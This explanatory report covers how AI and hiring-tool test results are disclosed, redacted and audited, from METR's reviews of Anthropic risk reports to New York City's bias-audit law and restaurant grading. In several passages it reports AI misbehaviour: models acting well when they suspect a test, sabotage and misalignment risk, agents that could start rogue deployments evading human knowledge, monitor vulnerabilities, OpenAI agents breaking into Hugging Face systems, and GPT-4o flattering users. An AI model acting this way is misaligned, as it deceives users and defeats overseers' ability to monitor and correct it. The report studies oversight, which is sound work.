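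The benefits company could promise not to sell its tool if fewer than a quarter of the flags were correct, or if the wrongful flag rate for any group was more than twice the rate for everyone else. The tool would narrowly pass on the first point, with 27% of its flags correct, and clearly fail on the second. Without that promise, the company could publish the 27% and describe the gap between groups as an area for improvement.

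A conclusion can also go out of date. Staufer and colleagues ask for "obsolescence criteria", changes that would make a test no longer valid, such as retraining the system or using it in a new setting. For the benefits tool, these should include a change in the share of ineligible claims. If the share fell from 2% to 1%, only about 15% of the flags would be correct, even if the software stayed the same. An agency that knew this could track the share and ask for a new test.

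McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to report how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them. A report on OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o that met this criterion would have mentioned that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

### What a developer may fairly withhold

Security is the strongest reason to leave details, such as instructions for growing a dangerous virus, out of a test report. The benefits company faces a milder security risk, since a fraudster who knew exactly which signals led to a flag could avoid them.

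A developer can often remove dangerous details from a test report and still leave useful information. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, the developer blacks out the name of a pathogen and four steps of a laboratory method, but readers can still see what kind of task it was, that the missing steps were about 600 words long, and that the question was of average difficulty. When even this would reveal too much, the developer can show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement about them in the report. McCaslin and colleagues do not mark a report down for details withheld in this way.

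Privacy is also a good reason to leave details out of a report. Nobody needs to read real people's benefit claims, and Staufer and colleagues would let auditors describe their backgrounds as a group instead of individually.

Esposito and Zhang would keep test questions secret while they are in use, because developers could train on them. But they want regulators to require details of the testing procedures, such as who wrote the hardest questions, whether anyone checked for leaks into training data, and when the benchmark was last substantially updated.

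Trade secrets cause the most argument. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, such as source code or a training method. Very little on the checklist qualifies. A rival who learned that the tool wrongly flags 490 of 9,800 eligible claims would be no closer to building a copy. The rival might use the figure to win customers, which is one of the intended benefits of disclosure.

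The exact test setup is harder to classify, because the prompts and supporting software that bring out a model's best performance may themselves be valuable. A company could reasonably keep them from the public but disclose how many hours the testers spent and what kinds of tools the model had.

Charnock and colleagues describe a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for reports by outside evaluators. The developer could remove information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. But an unfavourable finding is often commercially sensitive too, so much depends on who decides what to remove. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluator to keep editorial control.

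### Marking what is missing

Readers of a redacted report can see that text is missing but not whether it matters. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators tell readers whether any redactions are material. A redaction is material if seeing the missing text might change a reader's conclusion, or make the reader much more or less sure of it.

For the benefits tool, the note on a harmless redaction could read, "We removed the list of signals because it would help people avoid checks. The error rates do not depend on it." The note on a material redaction might read, "The company removed the error rates for two groups. Without them, readers cannot judge whether the tool is fair." The tester should write the second note rather than the company, because it would embarrass the company.

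METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, put this into practice in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. Readers know what METR concluded and that they cannot check much of the reasoning, which is frustrating but far better than not being told that evidence is missing.

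A short statement about omissions is useful even when nothing has been left out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but made no redactions. A right to block publication is more worrying than a right to redact, because the public may never hear of a blocked review. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers who insist on such a right should at least have to disclose that a review took place, along with its purpose and dates.

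Summaries can also lose important information without a visible redaction. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how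 close the judgement was.

### A full report for the regulator and a summary for everyone else

The usual compromise is to give a regulator the full report and publish a summary. The EU's Code of Practice takes this approach. A regulator can read trade secrets and dangerous details under a duty of confidentiality, and the public gets something short enough to read. The company also has a reason to write an honest summary, because a regulator with legal powers can compare it with the full report.

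But a regulator with too few technical staff may file the full report without reading it and never make that comparison, which would leave the public with only the company's own account. Illinois addresses this by requiring an independent auditor who can see the unredacted versions.

Charnock and colleagues think a summary is not enough, even for the most sensitive assessments. They compare four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that an assessment took place, a summary, and a detailed report. A statement alone can create a false sense of security, and a summary does not let outsiders judge the evidence. They recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, with narrow rights to redact. They accept that such reports take more work and carry more risk of exposing sensitive information, which may make companies less willing to take part voluntarily.

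The case for more detail is even stronger for a benefits tool. The company could remove the few signals that fraudsters could exploit, the personal data and any valuable code from its full report without changing the results. The people the tool flags did not choose it and cannot switch to another, so they have a stronger claim than most customers to see its error rates. A summary that gave them only the 94.9% would omit the test's main finding.

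## How complete and accurate are the reports published so far?

Few published reports would do well against that checklist, and several research teams have put numbers on how far they fall short.

### Scoring what developers disclose

Since 2023, a group of mostly American academics has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a company a point for each of 100 things it discloses about its flagship general-purpose model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people started using their models.

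Openness probably fell by less than the full 18 points, because the researchers changed some of the indicators and added companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The index also gives points for disclosing information without checking whether it is true, and a developer could earn them by fully describing a poor test. Still, IBM disclosed 95 of the 100 items and remains in business, so many of the omissions by other companies are probably choices, although IBM may have fewer secrets that rivals want.

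Reuel and colleagues examined individual scores instead of companies. Their software covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders disclosed 16.6% of these settings and the developers disclosed none.

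For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. In the few cases where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Different prompts or settings may explain many of these disagreements, but nobody can tell without knowing the settings. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the software has not collected.

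Developers also choose which risks to report on. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), another study Reuel worked on, compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 183 later sources. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact was thin and had declined over time, while outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more rigorously. Outsiders can't fill every gap, since only the developer knows where its data came from. The study's interviews suggest that developers give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or a regulator requires them. This finding supports a legal duty fairly directly.

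AI medical devices are a useful comparison because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them before sale. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices for transparency on a 17-point scale and found an average of 3.3. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure. After the FDA issued guidelines in 2021, the average rose by only 0.88 points.

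The FDA may have seen far more than the summaries contain, so a low score doesn't show that a device is unsafe or that nobody tested it. But a hospital choosing between two approved devices would often find no error rate for either. The same could happen in the EU if regulators get thorough technical files while the public instructions stay vague.

Readers also need to know what result a developer would have considered unacceptable, which developers describe in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

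Nuclear power is a demanding comparison for such a young industry, but a company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The scores measure written promises, which a company may exceed or fail to keep. When a framework promises only to act on "severe" risks, though, it is hard to show from published test results that the company broke that promise.

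### Reports that came late or not at all

Several developers have released a model before its report, or without one. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, on February 2, 2025, but did not publish the system card until February 25. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model was generally available. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking a transparency commitment it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul.

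OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson said the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI also released Grok 4 without a card. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. xAI published a card about six weeks after the release.

Google's explanation is weak, because an experimental model can harm people as easily as a finished one if the public can use it. OpenAI's argument was better, because a model less capable than ones the company has already tested may add little risk. The EU's Code of Practice has since created a similar exemption, but a company must justify it to the AI Office. All four releases came before the reporting duties in the EU and California took effect.

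A report published on time can still be wrong for months. Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal security blog, the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively worsened its rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Until then, readers and, apparently, Anthropic itself had relied on the better rating in good faith.

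### Publishing the best of ten

A developer can also mislead readers by choosing among accurate results. Suppose it trains ten variants of a model that are all equally good. On an endlessly long test, each would score 70. A real test has a limited number of questions, so luck moves each score up or down. With a standard error of 2, about two-thirds of the scores will fall between 68 and 72. The highest of ten such scores is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

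70 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 73

The developer publishes the 73 and doesn't mention the other nine. The more variants it tries, the better its model appears.

| Variants tested | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 71.1 |
| 10 | 73.1 |
| 27 | 74.0 |
| 100 | 75.0 |

If a rival has a better model, with a true score of 72, and tests it once on the same benchmark, the developer with ten variants will still publish the higher score about two times in three. This can happen without anyone falsifying anything, and an auditor who checked the winning run would find no fault with it. The developer can correct the problem with little extra work by testing the winning variant again on fresh questions, where it will score 70 on average, and publishing that result.

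*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. It found that a few large companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which could help a company tune its models to voters' tastes. To show the effect of luck, the researchers entered identical copies of one model, which received different scores.

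LMArena, the organisation behind the ranking, disputed some of the figures and the simulations. It said that private testing was open to any provider, and that votes cast after a model's release correct for early luck. The arithmetic supports that last point. If a variant scores 73 after 3,000 votes and its next 9,000 votes reflect its true level of 70, its overall score falls below 71. But companies announce their ranking at launch, when luck affects the score most, and few readers check it again a month later. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, though that doesn't affect the statistics.

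Readers needed to know which version of Llama 4 had earned its LMArena score, and more votes would not have solved that problem. Meta entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. When LMArena tested the version that Meta had released to the public, it ranked 32nd.

### Accurate scores that mislead

A published score can be too high if the model saw the test questions in training. Suppose that 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions leaked into the training data. A model that answers all of those correctly, along with 60% of the other 700, scores 72%. On new questions of the same difficulty, it would score 60%. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems to match a well-known public test for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Several families of models did worse on the new problems. The strongest models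 showed little sign of this gap, so leaks don't explain every high score.

A test may also fail to measure the harm readers care about. A developer might ask a chatbot 1,000 openly dangerous questions and report that it refused 99% of them. That result is weak evidence of how the chatbot would respond to a user who splits one dangerous question into ten innocent ones. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o measured whether users liked the model but did not detect that it was flattering them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that many were meant to measure contested ideas, such as "safety" or "reasoning", but did not clearly define them. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

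Running more trials also does not solve the problem of models that recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, 3,000 clean runs put a limit on its failure rate only in situations that look like tests to it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR (2026) raised the same concern in March when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work.

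These faults do not show up in a score, and even a careful reader can rarely find them from the report alone. Someone outside the company has to see the underlying evidence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. It began with a pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, 2025). Both the report and the review changed during the process. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the Opus 4.6 report generally presented its evidence clearly but found several of its supporting claims weak. The public version of that report left out five passages that METR had read.

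In May 2026, METR (2026) published a harsher review of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk from AI automating the company's research was acceptable. The original review found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR has no legal powers, but it prompted Anthropic to revise its argument, though only after the report was public.

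Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic supports the estimate with eight claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly.
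- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- Misalignment that appears only in certain situations would probably not lead to catastrophe, because of safeguards such as software that monitors the company's AI agents.

These claims provide several layers of reassurance. If a model were misaligned, the safeguards might still stop it, and if they failed, the model might still be too limited to do catastrophic damage.

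Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in October 2026. They had only the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but they could not check most of the evidence because they did not test the models or inspect the monitoring system.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and put much less weight on the safeguards or on alignment training, which is meant to give a model the right aims. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because limited capability protects people only until somebody trains a better model, which takes Anthropic months.

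Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This is a more serious criticism than a disagreement about the rating, because methods that might miss a higher risk provide poor evidence for the rating even if it is correct.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led the evaluators to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reader of the public report would have trusted the safeguards too much. The missing examples were material under the definition that Charnock and colleagues propose, because seeing them changed a careful reader's view.

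Anthropic commented on the review before publication. METR made small changes to wording and clarity and improved one point of method, but did not change its conclusions. Anthropic has said more about METR's heavily redacted November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that outsiders would find the redacted version harder to verify, but defended the redactions on commercial grounds.

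The November assessment also shows that a single published figure can leave out a lot of uncertainty. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on tasks with a clear right answer. Brinsa reports that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. Their main calculation gave 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR published this uncertainty, but acknowledged that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

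### A report the companies could not veto

METR had more independence when it wrote about several companies at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any human knowing or permitting it. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

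The companies had no right to approve this report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after hearing from them.

| | Misalignment review, October 2026 | Frontier Risk Report | Research speed-up assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What METR could use | The internal Risk Report | Internal models and private information | Private test scores, internal training metrics and interviews, but no unreleased models |
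| Could the company block publication? | Yes | No, but it could leave the project earlier | No |
| Redactions | Allowed, but Anthropic made none | Allowed for private information | Allowed, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |

The middle column is less strict than it looks. A company could leave the project without METR telling anyone, up until it approved the use of its private information. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined and then left because it disliked the findings. This is the same problem as with the ten variants, except that companies rather than scores may be missing. METR also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were left out without a note.

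METR also admits, with unusual frankness, that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected the terms it offered and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Those comparisons would have been particularly useful to a bank choosing a supplier or a regulator deciding whom to inspect first. METR still stands by its conclusions.

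Anthropic has since offered better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the October review, it announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company argues that publishing some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders should see the evidence and report on it. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. However, Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

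This kind of access also has limits. Charnock and colleagues describe how the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, investigating how the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

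In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. Even an honest report published before then would have omitted them.

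## What happened when New York City made employers publish bias audits?

Researchers have scored reports from AI developers, most of whom published them voluntarily. New York City's Local Law 144 has required some employers to publish test results since it took effect in July 2023. It was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software, so it is a real-world test of mandatory publication.

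### What employers have to do

The law covers automated employment decision tools, which use machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist" narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

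An employer with such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the latest audit in the employment section of its website. It must also tell applicants that the tool will assess them, at least ten business days in advance, according to the blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Applicants can ask for a different process, but the employer must offer one only if another law requires it, such as for a disability.

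Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The employer, as the deployer, pays them rather than the company that built the tool, because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Suppose a CV-screening tool assesses 200 men and 200 women, and passes 60 men and 36 women. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, so the impact ratio for women is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60.

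Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so the employer could publish the 0.60 and keep using the tool. But under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies have long used, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of discriminatory impact. Publishing 0.60 to comply with the city's law may therefore help a rejected applicant sue the employer.

For tools that score people instead of passing or failing them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object in *Auditing the Audits* that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. For example, an employer might interview only the 40 applicants with the highest scores.

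| | Men | Women | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Got an interview | 30 of 200 (15%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 0.33 |

The employer would publish the 1.00.

Many applicants also don't state their sex or race, and the audit leaves them out of the ratio. Suppose another 50 people applied to the first employer without giving their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 36 of 250 and the ratio would be 0.48. If the tool passed all 50 instead, the ratio would be 1.15. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely. Under a milder assumption about who the missing people were, the figure was 28%.

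Chance also affects the measured ratios, so with 200 people in each group, a measured ratio of 0.60 is consistent with a true ratio from about 0.42 to 0.86. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The law does not cover age or disability.

Finally, the ratio compares the rates at which groups are selected, but doesn't measure whether the people selected were qualified. A tool that chose men carefully and women at random could get a perfect 1.00 if it selected the same share of each.

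### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find these audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, for up to half an hour each. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. They ended up with audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had posted both.

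The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. At the time, 124 of the employers had no job open in the city, but the share with an audit was also 5% among the 267 with an open job there.

Even where an audit existed, it could be hard to find. Some employers put theirs in a page footer and others in a list of frequently asked questions. The city keeps no central collection. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one.

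### Why a missing audit did not prove a breach

Nobody can tell how many of the 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law, because nobody knows how many used a tool that the law covers. If only the 18 employers that published audits used one, then every covered employer had published its audit, but if 180 did, only a tenth had.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. One with no audit on its website may use no hiring software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool because the score is only one factor among several, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit it doesn't want to publish. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

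Coverage also depends on how an employer uses a tool. Two companies could buy the same software, but only one would have to audit it if the other said its managers give more weight to interviews. A rejected applicant would have no way to check that claim.

This discretion removes the pressure that failing to publish is supposed to create. Most companies that publish no audit may have nothing to publish, so people can't reasonably assume they are hiding bad results.

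It also lets employers choose which results the public sees. The audits that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began. It may have done so because it stopped using the tool, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

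In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding, although it looks worse. The reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, and if 2.3% of ratios were low and scattered at random, about half of the reports would include at least one.

### Inside the audits

*Auditing Work*, the companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), draws on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts. Many had trouble getting data because the employer had hired them, but the software company held the records and had no duty to share them. One client had no data on applicants' sex, so it assumed an even split because the American population is split roughly evenly.

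*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules left many choices to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

Some published audits were close to worthless. The law allows artificial test data when an employer has too few real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found audits whose applicant scores came from a random number generator, so the results did not measure how the hiring tools treat women.

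Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool. Audits of HireVue's software posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others appeared to contain some identical results. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but a reader can't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit, which may use a much stricter cut-off than the others.

In the interviews, several auditors credited the law with making clients think about their use of AI, often after some initial denial. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether that helped applicants, because the human recruiters who replaced the software may be more biased, and nobody has to publish impact ratios for the recruiters' decisions.

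### The comptroller checks the enforcers

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The comptroller's staff found one likely reason by calling the city's 311 hotline and pretending to have a complaint about a hiring tool. According to DLA Piper, 75% of these test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. (They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.) To complain, applicants also had to know that a covered tool had assessed them, which is hard to find out if the employer never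 sent a notice.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about the data and the auditors' independence. All 32 had published an audit, so the reviews covered only employers that were at least trying to comply. The department had not consulted the city's technology office, although it had an arrangement to do so.

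Wright and colleagues had believed that the department had no power to investigate without a complaint. The comptroller found that it had this power but rarely used it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since an agency that misses most complaints and rarely looks for violations will see little evidence of them. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, closer reviews of audits and more use of technical experts. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, and it did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the comptroller had found.

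### What the city has done since

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has been the department's commissioner since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and that the department now has a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools, pricing software and chatbots they use.

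Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). That should help Local Law 144, although hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel also take up enforcers' attention. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council also ordered a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees. Neither measure changes the definition that lets employers decide whether Local Law 144 covers them.

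### Did the duty fail, or its scope and enforcement?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that worked on the interviews, concluded that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. One explanation is that publication was the wrong remedy, because it has problems that better enforcement would not solve. Few applicants will find an audit, fewer will understand an impact ratio, and someone who needs a job will probably apply anyway. Applicants also can't compare the tool with human screening.

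The other explanation is that the city never really imposed the duty. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. An employer that saw a 1% chance of paying the full year's fine would expect to lose about $5,500, while publishing a low ratio could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. Not publishing would then be a sensible business decision.

The second explanation better accounts for how few audits appeared. The law made publication close to optional, so the 5% figure is poor evidence about what a firm duty would achieve. But weak enforcement can't explain why the published audits were so uninformative, because the rules allowed many of their faults, such as the median cut-off and the pooled data. Even if every employer had complied fully, New Yorkers would have had thousands of audits that didn't show how each employer's own use of its tool affected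 applicants.

Nobody knows whether the law reduced discrimination. Researchers would need comparable audits from the same employers over several years to find out, but some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023, and only 13 of them had a counterpart for 2024.

### Lessons for other laws

The most important change would be to widen the law's scope. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. A law could also require employers that consider themselves exempt to register that claim. The EU AI Act has a similar requirement for providers that decide their systems are not high-risk, which gives inspectors at least a list to start from.

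Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit each audit to the enforcing agency before they use the tool. The agency would publish all the audits in one place, in a standard format, and keep the old versions. Students would no longer have to click through 19 pages looking for a document that may not exist, and the agency could spot a late audit without waiting for a complaint.

The audit should use the employer's real cut-off, explain where the data came from, and show how far missing information could change the result. Auditors also need a right to get data from the software company. A national government or the EU could grant that right, though a city may be unable to.

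Legislators also have to decide what happens after a bad result. New York required employers to publish evidence that others could use against them but did not require them to fix anything, which gives employers a reason to hide bad results. A minimum ratio would at least force a response, though it would be crude. Protecting employers from lawsuits over published results would encourage honesty, but it would hurt applicants whom the tool had treated unfairly. A fair compromise might be to protect only employers that publish promptly and correct the problem within a few months.

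Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which applies from October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires only notices rather than bias audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The notices will tell applicants that a tool assessed them, but not how it treats people like them.

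## Do published results help users and the people affected?

New York's employers published too little for anyone to tell whether bias audits help job applicants. The evidence is better for restaurants and hospitals, because some American governments have published results for almost all of those in an area, and economists have compared what happened before and after publication.

### A letter in the restaurant window

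In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a card with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C, and a restaurant below 70 had to display its numerical score. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, so the main change was that diners could see the result.

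In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie combined inspection records with the sales tax payments of 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% for those with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. Hygiene scores rose by 5.3%.

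Scores also rose by 3.9% in cities that had not yet made display compulsory, but most restaurants there could expect the duty to reach them within months. The rise is therefore weak evidence that a standard format matters more than a legal duty, and Jin and Leslie warn against reading much into the comparison.

Higher scores don't prove that kitchens were cleaner, because inspectors may have become more lenient once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. Jin and Leslie addressed this by reporting that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20% in Los Angeles, relative to the rest of California. Nearly 30 places, from New York to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited the drop in illness in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

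Ho and colleagues had also believed the figure. While designing a trial of restaurant grades for Seattle, they collected many more years of illness data and found that southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history shortly before the grade cards were introduced. The main cause seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Illness was already falling by 1998. That year, reported salmonella rates fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When the researchers reran the original analysis as if other southern counties had introduced the cards, they found the same apparent benefit there.

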